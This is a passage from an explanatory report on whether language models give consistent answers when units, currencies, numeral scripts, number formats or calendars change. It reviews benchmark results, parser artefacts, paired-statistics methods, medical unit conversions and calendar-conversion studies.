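By comparison, Mistral's score on percentages barely changed, from 91.6% in standard form to 91.4% after rewriting, even though 44 problems went from right to wrong and 42 went from wrong to right. Atta-Duncan did not rerun the full benchmark, so some of these changes may be random variation between runs. Random variation is a much less plausible explanation for the unit errors, because it would not produce 288 changes in one direction and 7 in the other.

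Atta-Duncan decided in advance that a gap of 3 percentage points would be large enough to matter. Seven of the 25 combinations of system and rewriting had a larger gap that was also statistically significant. Mistral did worse on units and fractions, all three Qwen systems did 6 to 8 points worse on fractions, and both versions of the larger Qwen did worse on scientific notation.

The last of these results is partly an artefact. Qwen wrote longer answers when the problem used scientific notation, and Atta-Duncan had capped its answers at 1,024 tokens. The larger Qwen reached the cap on 85 of the 1,000 prompts at the lower precision and on 110 at the higher. Of the answers it finished, 98.6% and 99.6% were correct, respectively. A higher cap might have removed most of the gap, although the unfinished answers may have been to the problems that were hardest for Qwen.

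### When the marking causes the failure

To compare thousands of answers, a tester needs a parser, a program that finds the final answer in the model's text and reads it as a number. If the parser can read only some formats, it can create differences that have nothing to do with the model. For example, a model given a number in scientific notation often answers in scientific notation. A parser that can't read this format will reject those answers but accept answers to the other versions of the question, making the model appear to lack invariance.

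This happened in Atta-Duncan's study. The original parser accepted "1.494e4", a computer format for 14,940, but rejected "1.494 x 10^4", which is how most people would type it. The prompt had asked for a number without saying which formats were allowed. Atta-Duncan then ran a fixed syntax audit on the rejected answers. The audit removed formatting marks, ignored capitals and converted ordinary scientific notation to the computer format. It then ran the same parser on the answers again.

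| System | Scientific notation, original parser | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 14.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% |

Without the audit, Mistral Small 4 would have seemed almost unable to use scientific notation, though it handled this format better than any other system did. Orbit correctness across the five systems would have ranged from 57.4% to 78.5%, instead of from 84.8% to 98.1%. The audit did not reduce Mistral's unit errors. "3630 meters" is a readable answer, so a check of the format alone would have accepted it.

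The same problem has affected other studies. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve differently worded prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under a rigid marking method. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, but it fell to 0.5 when another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The researchers conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the marking. Some of it seems to be real, though, because when people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions received the same mark under all twelve templates.

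Jawandhia and colleagues had to review 15–20% of their 5,214 answers by hand, often because of mismatches such as "1/2" and "0.5". Errors in later stages of the analysis can also distort the results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) measured how often models bluff in a game and first reported rates of zero for some rewordings of the rules. A corrected version traced the zeros to the analysis code.

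A parser for the shopkeeper's loan would have to read 4,50,000 as 450,000 and accept Devanagari digits. A language model judge wouldn't need such rules written for it, but it might itself misread an unfamiliar format. For exact conversions, it is probably safer to use a program tested on every format in the orbit and have a person check a sample of the answers it rejects.

### Disagreement as an error alarm

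If a model gives different answers to equivalent versions of a problem, at least one answer must be wrong. Atta-Duncan used 120 of the problems to test whether disagreement could therefore serve as a warning when nobody knows the right answer. Each system answered three versions of a problem, and the most common answer became its final one. The three answers differed in 122 of 1,200 trials, but the final answer was wrong in only one of these, so the other 121 were false alarms. Three paraphrases that left the numbers unchanged produced only 15 disagreements, all of them false alarms.

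This was a weak test of the alarm because the majority answer was almost always right, which left few errors to find. Disagreement might be more informative on harder problems. Even a false alarm means the system gave a wrong or unreadable answer to one version, and a user who had asked only that version would have received that answer.

Atta-Duncan's templates are artificial, and three of the five rewritings appear in only one template each, so their effects may be specific to those sums. The systems were small or heavily compressed, and four of the five ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current models. The study also did not test judgments, which require a different kind of measurement.

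### Measuring judgments

Without an answer key, a tester can still compare a model's answers to two versions of the same question. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared answers for 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, with each probability stated as a chance of success in one version and a chance of failure in the other. The models saw each version separately, gave a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain, and rated the risk from 1 to 5. For every pair, the researchers recorded whether the recommendation changed and how much the risk rating moved.

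Pairing matters because some loans are far riskier than others. If a model rates four loans 1, 2, 4 and 5 in dollars and 2, 3, 4 and 5 in rupees, the averages are 3 and 3.5, a small difference compared with the spread among the loans. The paired differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which show more clearly that the rupee ratings are never lower. In general,

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

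so the more closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, the less noise remains in the difference between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example that compares two models on 164 programming problems. Without pairing, their scores would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

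Measuring repeat noise also requires repeated runs. Suppose a model calls a loan too risky with probability *p* when the sum is in dollars and *q* when it is in cents. One run of each version will give different verdicts with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). If *p* and *q* are both 0.7, the model's probabilities are invariant, but the two verdicts will still differ 42% of the time. Two runs of the dollar version would also differ 42% of the time, and this repeat-noise baseline shows that the unit had no effect.

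When *p* and *q* differ, the baseline is the average of the disagreement within each version, *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting it from the disagreement between versions leaves (*p* − *q*)². With *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.9, the versions disagree 34% of the time and the baseline is 30%. The excess is only 4 percentage points, although the share of unfavourable verdicts has risen by 20 points, so a tester who reports only the excess will make a large effect look small.

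The difference *p* − *q* also has a weakness, because it can cancel out across questions. If a model judges half of the loans more harshly in dollars and the other half more harshly in rupees, by the same amount, the average difference is zero. It is therefore best to report both measures. Zhang and colleagues did so for a subset of their scenarios, running each version three times, and found that disagreement between versions was well above the baseline. For forecasts, inconsistency can also be measured by how much an opponent could win by betting against the inconsistent answers.

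A model that calls every loan too risky will pass a test of invariance to currency. To catch this, a tester can add changes that ought to matter, as in CheckList's directional tests. If the verdict never changes even when the loan falls from 5,000 dollars to 5, the model's invariance to currency is not evidence that it handles currencies well.

### Noise from servers and rewording

Some repeat noise remains under greedy decoding because computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that servers process several requests together, and that the order of addition depends on how the requests are grouped. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

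*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time rather than in groups, where the outcome can still depend on whether the server reuses stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same opening. The paper also cites research in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. A tester who runs all the dollar prompts on one server and all the rupee prompts on another could mistake a difference between servers for an effect of currency. Running the versions in random order on the same server avoids this.

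Even on one server, a change of unit also changes the wording, and any rewording might alter a few answers. Paraphrases that keep the original unit can serve as a second baseline. *Framing Matters* (2026) used paraphrases this way to study how the way a story is told affects models' decisions. Adding value-laden language changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Making the story more vivid changed them no more often than paraphrasing did, so without this baseline those changes would have looked like an effect of vividness. A model that changes its verdict after a paraphrase still violates invariance, but not because of a change in currency.

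### When can a tester say that nothing changed?

A test that is too small may miss a real effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, addresses this problem in experiments on whether retraining alters a model's behaviour, and the method can also be used for changes of format. The first step is a null test, in which the same model answers the same questions twice, so any difference between the runs is noise. In one set of 180 prompts, two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

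Kaplan then calculates the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. This was roughly 3 points for a model that gave the same kind of answer about 95% of the time, and between 8 and 11 points for one whose answers were split 63 to 37. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. Adding versions of the same question helps less, because the answers to them tend to be alike. Kaplan's 180 prompts were six wordings each of 30 questions, and Kaplan treats them as 30 independent items when estimating the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for both pairing and this kind of clustering.

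To show that a change of format makes no practical difference, a tester has to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did this for three styles of prompt on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. None of the eight models' scores differed significantly between styles. An equivalence test confirmed that any differences were negligible for the strongest models, but could not confirm this for the small models because their scores varied too much.

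The same reasoning applies to the shopkeeper's loan. Suppose a lender decides that a 5-percentage-point difference in refusal rates between dollars and cents would matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to +3 points, the lender can conclude that the average effect is too small to matter. If it runs from −9 to +11, it also includes zero, but the unit could still change the verdict for one in ten borrowers.

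## Do models' answers change with the unit, currency or numeral script?

Models' answers often change with the unit, currency or numeral script when the task is recall or calculation. Models that gave a country's income correctly in dollars have given badly wrong figures in Sudanese pounds, and models that could add numbers in the digits 0–9 have failed at the same sums in Thai or Tamil digits. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, which usually had to reply with only a number and no working. The newest large models in these experiments are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, all from 2025. Comparable tests of the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find, and those models may well do better. Smaller recent models can still make mistakes. Mistral Small 4, released in 2026, made the largest of the unit errors that Atta-Duncan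 reported.

### The default unit

Bui and colleagues tested seven models with downloadable weights, all released in 2024: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 7B, and Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B and 8B. "70B" means that a model has 70 billion weights. The researchers asked the models for GDP per capita in 148 countries, the prices of foods such as rice and beans, and the distances between large cities.

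The first step was to ask the question without a unit, to find each model's default unit. The table gives the average over the seven models.

| Fact | Default unit |
|---|---|
| GDP per capita | US dollars 80%, the country's own currency 17%, other 3% |
| Food prices in countries that use kilograms | per kilogram 100% |
| Food prices in the United States | per pound 100% |
| Distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan | kilometres 100% |
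| Distances in the United States | miles 73%, kilometres 27% |

The models mostly used the units customary in the place they were asked about for weights and distances, but they gave GDP in dollars, following international custom. Someone who asks about India's GDP without naming a currency will therefore probably get a figure in dollars.

### The same fact in another unit

The researchers then named the unit. They asked for each country's GDP per capita in 112 currencies (16,576 questions), and for the food prices and distances in ten units each. Some units, such as the kilogram, are used daily almost everywhere, while others, such as the Ottoman mile, are obsolete.

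Few of the answers were exactly right, so the researchers scored how close each one came. If *a* is the model's answer and *t* is the true value, the score is

100 × (1 − average of min(|*a* − *t*| / *t*, 1)).

If the true value is 20,000 dollars, an answer of 15,000 is 25% off and scores 75. An answer of 40,000 or more scores 0, because the formula caps errors at 100%. A score of 57 therefore means that the errors, after capping, averaged 43%, not that 57% of the answers were correct.

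The default unit produced the best score in 28 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five sets of facts. In 22 of those 28, its lead over the second-best unit was statistically significant. The table shows some of the scores.

| Fact | Unit | Llama 3.3 70B | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per capita | US dollar | 72 | 63 |
| | euro | 62 | 53 |
| | the country's own currency | 59 | 39 |
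| | Sudanese pound | 3 | 1 |
| Food prices, kilogram countries | kilogram | 57 | 42 |
| | pound | 29 | 25 |
| | jin (500 grams) | 17 | 19 |
| Food prices, United States | pound | 73 | 66 |
| | kilogram | 75 | 57 |
| Distances, kilometre countries | kilometre | 75 | 64 |
| | mile | 71 | 55 |
| | li (500 metres) | 61 | 45 |

Llama 3.3 70B's score on food prices fell from 57 to 29 when the question asked for the price per pound instead of per kilogram. It fell to 17 for the Chinese jin, although a jin is exactly half a kilogram. Replacing kilometres with miles made much less difference. For American food prices, the model did slightly better in kilograms than in pounds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

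The scores for GDP in a country's own currency are also low. On average, the models' answers about a country's income were more accurate in dollars than in local currency.

Writing the prompts in the currency's own language did not close the gap. With Korean prompts, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars, and with Turkish prompts it scored 57 points lower in lira than in dollars.

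### Figures that nobody converted

Many of the low scores are what one would expect if a model recalled the figure in its default unit and gave it without converting it. The score for such an answer depends on the direction of the mistake. Giving the correct price per kilogram when asked for the price per pound is 120% too high and scores 0, while giving the correct American price per pound when asked for the price per kilogram is 55% too low and scores 45. The fall from 57 to 29 therefore can't be compared directly with the results for American food. Llama scored 75 for American prices in kilograms, well above 45, so it must have converted many of them.

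The same effect complicates the results for currencies. After the US dollar, the best average scores were for the euro, the British pound and the Australian, Canadian, Singapore and New Zealand dollars. In 2021 each of these was worth between about 0.7 and 1.4 US dollars. A correct US dollar figure labelled as Australian dollars would still score 75. A US dollar bought about 300 Sudanese pounds, so the same substitution would score almost nothing. Exchange rates can't be the whole explanation, because the Panamanian balboa is worth exactly one US dollar and was not among these six. The models' familiarity with a currency probably matters too.

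Bui and colleagues also found that their three largest models averaged 43 for the currencies of high-income countries, "34% better" than for those of low-income countries. They don't specify whether this means percent or points, so the average for low-income countries could be about 32 or about 9. Part of the gap may come from exchange rates, since many rich countries use the euro or another currency close in value to the dollar, but a user in Sudan gets a wrong figure whatever the cause.

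### Showing the working

In the tests described so far, the models had to recall a figure and convert it without writing anything down. Bui and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives, asking about each step in a separate question and using chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to explain its reasoning before it answers.

Both worked well for the three largest models. Without chain-of-thought prompting, their scores in other currencies were on average 72% lower than in dollars. With it, they were 1% higher than the dollar scores obtained without it. For food prices and distances, gaps of 29–73% shrank to 4–9%. The smaller models improved less, and their scores in other currencies remained 44% below their dollar scores. When the models explained their answers about GDP, they started from the dollar figure 91% of the time.

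The comparison slightly favors the models because they gave their dollar answers without showing their working. Explaining those answers might have raised the dollar scores too, and some of the gap would then remain.

Longer answers also cost more. At one provider's prices for Llama 3.3 70B, chain-of-thought prompting added 302% to the cost of a GDP figure in another currency and 185–210% for weights and lengths. The researchers point out that this cost falls on people who don't use the default unit, many of whom live in poorer countries. Many newer models reason before they answer any question, which should make unconverted figures rarer, but a question in an unusual currency may still need more reasoning than the same question in dollars.

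### Digits in other scripts

Changing the numeral script, unlike changing the unit, doesn't change the number in a question. For example, 1,729 and १७२९ have the same digits in the same order, so a model that can read both has to do the same calculation for either. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the script affects models' answers with their 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, on numbers of up to eight digits. The four large models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024.

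The researchers first checked whether the models could read the digits, by asking them to rewrite 30 numbers from each of the 20 other scripts using the digits 0–9. Claude rewrote 92% of them correctly, GPT-4o and Gemini 89%, and Llama 77%. In ten scripts, including Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, all four models rewrote every number correctly. Most of the errors were in a few scripts, including Osmanya, a rare script for Somali that several models mistook for Osage, a script for a Native American language.

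The models did far worse when they had to calculate. The prompt and the word for the operation were in English, and only the digits changed. Accuracy fell by an average of about 66–87%, depending on the model, compared with the same problems written with the digits 0–9. Gemini scored lowest.

So the models could read many of these digits, and they could do the arithmetic in 0–9, but they often failed when they had to do both at once. The test required the answer in the same script as the question, without any working, so it can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from reading the digits, calculating or writing the answer. A shopkeeper who types a sum in Devanagari digits and accepts an answer in 0–9 might find a smaller drop.

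Smaller models had trouble even with copying. Llama 3.1 8B copied 62% of the numbers correctly and Google's Gemma 3 4B copied 33%. The other three small models copied 4% or less, and all five did very badly at the sums.

### Prompts that help with unfamiliar digits

Reddy and colleagues found that telling the model the name of the script made no noticeable difference, but translating the word for the operation or the whole prompt helped. The best results came from a translated prompt that also listed which of the script's digits matched each digit from 0 to 9.

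To separate these effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a question changes the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4. A coefficient of *b* multiplies the odds by *e*ᵇ. They left out Gemini, which got too few sums right, and the five scripts on which the models often scored zero.

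| Change | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Perso-Arabic digits instead of 0–9 | 0.28 |
| Devanagari digits | 0.14 |
| Thai digits | 0.11 |
| Tamil digits | 0.03 |
| Chinese numerals | 0.03 |
| Translating the word for the operation | 1.45 |
| Translating the whole prompt | 1.27 |
| Translating the whole prompt and listing the digits | 1.79 |

On these estimates, a model that gets 80% of the sums right when they are written in the digits 0–9 would get about 35% right in Devanagari digits. A translated prompt with a list of the digits would raise this to 49%. In Tamil digits, which all four models could copy perfectly, accuracy would be only 12%, or 19% with that kind of prompt. The abstract says such prompts can "greatly narrow this gap", but the regression suggests that most of the gap usually remains.

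The table compares scripts with the number of tokens per digit held equal. Some scripts need more tokens per digit than others, and each additional token per digit reduced the odds by a further 18%.

The result for Chinese reflects a different way of building up numbers as well as different characters. The numbers were written in characters that include words for ten, hundred, thousand and ten thousand, so 3,826,995 begins with "three hundred and eighty-two ten-thousands".

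*ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026), a larger study of Arabic, tested 71 models on reading numbers in Arabic text, written in either Eastern Arabic digits (٠–٩) or 0–9. The 210 items included bare numbers, dates, addresses, quantities and prices. The models ranged from GPT-4, released in 2023, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The abstract gives accuracies from 14% to 99%, but the detailed results go down to zero, for Llama 3.1 405B when the prompt contained no examples.

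The style of prompt accounts for much of this range. Average accuracy was 29% without examples, 74% with three examples and 80% when the examples also showed reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% with plain examples but only 30% when they included reasoning. The marking program is a more likely cause of this drop than an inability to read the numbers. It looked for certain phrases that signal a final answer and, if it found none, could take the last number in the reply. Alhumud and colleagues don't report separate accuracy scores for the two sets of digits, so their benchmark is useful for choosing a prompt but can't show whether a model reads ٥ less well than 5.

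### Commas, points and lakhs

In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept the digits 0–9 and changed only the punctuation. When the models could answer in any format, Claude, GPT-4o and Llama mostly handled all six conventions, though usually with some loss of accuracy. Gemini did badly on all six. A second regression compared each convention with the American one.

| Convention | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
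|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 1 |
| 922 436.38 | 0.37 |
| 922'436,38 | 0.28 |
| 9,22,436.38 | 0.26 |
| 922 436,38 | 0.23 |
| 922.436,38 | 0.10 |

The models had most trouble with the format 922.436,38, which is used in much of Europe and Latin America and reverses the American use of commas and points. A model that gets 80% of the sums right in the American format would get about 29% right in this one. For Claude and GPT-4o, most of the errors in this format were wrong values rather than correct values with misplaced punctuation. A model could get a wrong value by reading "4.359", which is 4,359 in the American format, as a little more than four.

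When models were asked to answer in the same format as the question, the odds of a correct answer were 0.45 times those with a free choice of format. This matters to a business that wants its invoices in the local style. When the prompt also described the separators, the odds were 0.93 times the free-choice level, and with two worked examples they were 5.4 times that level. The examples eliminated almost all of Gemini's formatting errors, and most of its remaining mistakes were in the arithmetic.

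The Indian convention of writing 9,22,436.38 reflects how people in South Asia name large numbers. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so the shopkeeper's loan of 450,000 rupees is 4.5 lakh. Tests of how models handle these words are hard to find. The result for Indian digit grouping is the closest evidence, but it is only a rough guide, because a model might interpret "lakh" correctly and still misread a number with unusual commas. Models also did badly with Chinese numerals, which use words for large multiples too, but those numerals differ from "4.5 lakh" in too many other ways to show how models would handle it.

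### Units in medicine

Unit errors are especially dangerous in medicine, where laboratories commonly use two systems of units for blood tests. American laboratories usually report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which is based on mass, while those in many other countries use millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which is based on the number of molecules. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* gives 0.05551 as the factor for converting glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L, so 126 mg/dL is 7.0 mmol/L.

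Molecules of different substances have different masses, so no single conversion factor works for every test. To convert mmol/L to mg/dL, *Automatic detection and resolution of measurement-unit conflicts in aggregated data* gives factors of 88.57 for triglycerides, a type of fat, and 38.67 for HDL cholesterol. A result of 2 mmol/L is 177 mg/dL for triglycerides but 77 mg/dL for HDL. The two versions of a test result are exactly equivalent, but a reader needs to know the substance and use the right factor to see that.

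A direct test would give a model the same patient's results in each unit system and compare its answers, but published tests of this kind are hard to find. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, warn that results in mmol/L could cause further conversion errors, but their own test follows American conventions. Some indirect evidence does exist about how models handle medical units.

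Much of it comes from MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 1,000 patient notes, each with a question requiring one of 55 standard medical calculations. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) classified the errors that models made on 940 of these cases. One category was unit conversion, and the paper's example is a model that treats 134 micromoles per litre as 134 mg/dL. If the substance is creatinine, a waste product measured to check the kidneys, the right figure is about 1.5 mg/dL.

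Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made 204 unit-conversion errors when it reasoned step by step. Having it write a program for the arithmetic reduced the errors only to 181. Having it look up the medical formula instead reduced them to 107, and doing both reduced them to 83. This makes sense because a program multiplies correctly but uses whatever conversion the model puts in it, while a formula can specify which unit is needed. The counts are approximate because Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors. They compared its labels with those of medical experts for six other kinds of error, but not for unit conversion.

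Models can also convert when they shouldn't. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, both from 2024, the correct formula and the patient's values, and had them write a program to do the calculation. This raised the larger model's accuracy from 83.5%, when it did the arithmetic itself, to 90.5%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.3%, which could be chance. The researchers checked a sample of the remaining errors and found that some of the programs applied conversions the models had invented.

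The benchmark itself has had unit errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports more than 20 mistakes in the calculators that supply its correct answers. The calculator for a measure of insulin resistance multiplied where it should have divided to convert a unit, so a model that converted the value properly could have been marked wrong. Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty or outdated cases before their test, but scores from the original version should be treated with some caution.

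When a user doesn't name a unit, a model may not always answer in the same one. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both from 2023, and GPT-4o, from 2024, by repeatedly asking them for the normal ranges of laboratory tests. Across 726,000 replies, the units matched less than 80% of the time for 75 tests. Some of the mismatches were only differences of spelling, such as "liter" and "litre", so the units themselves changed less often than this suggests. But a real change can badly mislead a patient who compares a result in one unit with a range in another. For glucose, for example, 70–100 mg/dL is the same range as 3.9–5.6 mmol/L.

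*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a paired experiment in medicine, but it changes the layout of a patient's record and keeps the units the same. It presents real measurements of temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and similar signs as structured data, as sentences from a fixed template, and in the varied style of doctors' notes. It tested 17 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,624 questions. Most models could find a single value more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% when they had to compare values or count how many met a condition.

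Accuracy dropped when the measurements appeared in the style of doctors' notes. Those records were also two to three times as long as the others, so length may explain some of the drop. A test comparing mg/dL with mmol/L could avoid this problem by changing only the numbers and units in each note.

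## Do models' answers change with the calendar?

Models' answers change with the calendar when the models have to convert a date or calculate with one. Models from 2024 and early 2025 correctly answered only about a third of questions that gave a date in one calendar and asked for a date in another. A model that interprets a date correctly might still reach a different decision on a loan because of the calendar, but no published study appears to have tested this.

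### Why dates don't convert like lengths

Calendars differ in whether they follow the Sun, the Moon or both.

| Calendar | Follows | Days in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gregorian, Persian, Shaka (India's national calendar) | the Sun | 365 or 366 |
| Hijri | the Moon | 354 or 355 |
| Hebrew, Chinese | both | 353–355, or 383–385 with an extra month |

A solar calendar keeps its years in step with the seasons. A lunar calendar keeps its months in step with the phases of the Moon, which repeat every 29.53 days on average. Twelve lunar months last about 354.37 days, so the new year in the Hijri calendar, which is lunar, comes about 11 days earlier each solar year. A lunisolar calendar also uses lunar months but adds a thirteenth every two or three years to stay in step with the seasons, so the Chinese New Year moves between 21 January and 20 February (*AI Decodes Historical Chinese Archives to Reveal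 Lost Climate History*, 2026). The rules for adding a month can be intricate, and *Possible Reforms of the Tibetan Lunisolar Calendar* (2026) compares several Tibetan traditions that calculate dates differently.

Dates can't be converted between calendars by multiplying by a fixed number, as lengths can between units. A conversion program first counts the days from a fixed starting point to the date, adding up the lengths of the months and years in between. It then finds the date in the other calendar with the same count. If *A*(*d*) is the day count of a date *d* in the first calendar and *B* gives the day count for dates in the second, the converted date is *B*⁻¹(*A*(*d*)).

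Multiplication converts a Gregorian year to a Hijri year only roughly. The Hijri calendar starts in 622, and 2027 comes 1,405 solar years later. That is 1,405 × 365.24 / 354.37, or about 1,448 Hijri years. But 2027 contains parts of both 1448 and 1449, and the calculation can't give the month or the day.

Periods of time cause a different problem because the length of a year depends on the calendar. Suppose that on 31 March 2027 the lender offers the shopkeeper a second loan, repayable "within ten years". Ten Hijri years are about 3,544 days, or 9.7 Gregorian years. The deadline is 31 March 2037 if the years are Gregorian, but about 12 December 2036, 109 days earlier, if they are Hijri. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a payment of 5,000 dollars is worth 1,928 dollars at the start of the loan if it is due on the later date, and 1,983 dollars if it is due on the earlier one.

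These are different contracts, so a model may reasonably judge them differently. To ask the same question in both calendars, a tester has to state the last day or the number of days. Forecasts with a deadline need the same care. When a user writes only "within ten years" without naming a calendar, a model should specify which one it is assuming if the difference could matter.

### Whose calendar?

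A single day can have two Hijri dates. Traditionally, a Hijri month begins when somebody sees the new crescent moon after sunset on the 29th day of the month before. If nobody sees it, the old month gets a 30th day. Two countries can start a month a day apart because of clouds, their locations or their rules for accepting a sighting. Other authorities calculate the months in advance, as Saudi Arabia does for its official Umm al-Qura calendar. If one authority starts Shawwal 1448 on 9 March 2027 and another on 10 March, the shopkeeper's original deadline of 31 March is 23 Shawwal for the first and 22 for the second.

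In *Fanar-Sadiq*, Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers questions about Islam. Its language model passes dates to a separate program instead of converting them itself. The program uses the Umm al-Qura calendar and can warn the user that local sightings of the new moon may shift a date by a day.

Fiscal years also vary, since India's government and the US federal government end theirs on different dates and companies can choose their own. The gun maker Smith & Wesson ends its year in April, so the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2015 ended in April 2015, while the fourth quarter of the calendar year ran from October to December. Some people name a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts and others after the one in which it ends, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 can be called either "fiscal 2022" or "fiscal 2023".

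This confusion causes many of the remaining errors in *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026), which tested AI agents on 500 questions about company figures. Agents are models that can search and use other software, and these had access to a database from Daloopa, the company that employs both authors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% correctly with its reasoning mode on. Accuracy was about 96% for companies whose fiscal year ends in December, 79% for those whose year ends in September and 65% for those whose year ends in March. The March figure comes from only 11 correct answers out of 17, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 83%.

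Daloopa's database labels a fiscal year by the calendar year in which it starts, but the agents tended to look under the year in which it ends. The database's instructions didn't explain this convention. Kim and Huang attribute 29 of Claude's 46 errors to confusion about periods, though some of these had causes other than the naming convention, such as looking for an annual total under the year when the database stored it under the fourth quarter. They blame the missing instructions rather than the model's reasoning. That seems mostly fair, since reasoning alone can't reveal which convention a database uses, but an agent could still tell the user which twelve months its figure covers.

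*Fin-RATE* (2026), a test based on US company filings, also has an error category that includes answers for the wrong fiscal year or quarter. A more direct test would compare a model's answers when the same three months are given as a fiscal quarter and as dates, but published tests of this kind are hard to find.

### Conversion between six calendars

Miao, Fu and Wei (2025), in *SPAN*, tested whether models can convert dates between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka calendars. Each question gave today's date in one calendar. Some questions then asked for the date in another calendar a few days or weeks earlier or later, and others for the date of a festival up to five years away. The researchers set "today" to 1 July in every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, which produced 37,380 questions.

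The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Average accuracy was 34.5%, and no model exceeded 80% at any date. The models could show their working and usually did, so the low scores don't come from having to answer immediately.

Even 34.5% overstates how well the models could convert dates. Half of the questions asked whether a given date was correct, and the answer was always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would have got them all right. The models scored 19 percentage points higher on these questions than on those that asked for a date, which means they produced the correct date only about 25% of the time.

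All six models did much worse on future dates than on past ones. They were also 4 to 17 points less accurate when converting into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. Miao and colleagues suspect that this is because text on the web usually starts from a Gregorian date. Festivals make up 64% of the questions that start from a Gregorian date and 41% of the rest, and four of the six models did better on questions about festivals. But this difference would explain only about 3 points of the gap. If models reason mainly in Gregorian dates, a model given a Hijri date has to start with the conversion it does worse.

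GPT-4o did far better when it wrote a short program that called a conversion tool. The system, called Time Agent, ran the program and used the result to answer. The same approach also works for other kinds of conversion.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 43.69% |
| OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model | 59.29% |
| Time Agent | 95.31% |

The 95.31% shows that GPT-4o could use the tool properly, but not that the dates were right, because the researchers used the same tool to produce the answer key. If the tool started a Hijri month on the wrong day, the agent's answer and the key would contain the same error. The tool's Hijri dates come from a library that uses a fixed cycle of month lengths, and the dates can differ by a day from those in Saudi Arabia's Umm al-Qura calendar. A model that followed Umm al-Qura could therefore lose marks for a correct answer.

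Newer scores on this test are hard to find. Longer reasoning seems to help, since o1 outscored the other models, and many current systems can run code without a specially built agent. So the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do far better than 34.5%, at least on dates for which the calendar's rules are fixed.

### A calendar that starts again

The Japanese era calendar has the same months and days as the Gregorian calendar but numbers its years from the start of each era, which now changes when a new emperor takes the throne. The Heisei era ended on 30 April 2019, in its 31st year, and the Reiwa era began the next day. Converting a year requires only a list of eras and a subtraction. For example, 2025 is Reiwa 7, because 2025 − 2018 = 7.

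*Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and nine small models, five built for Japanese and four trained mainly on English.

| Task | Example of a correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
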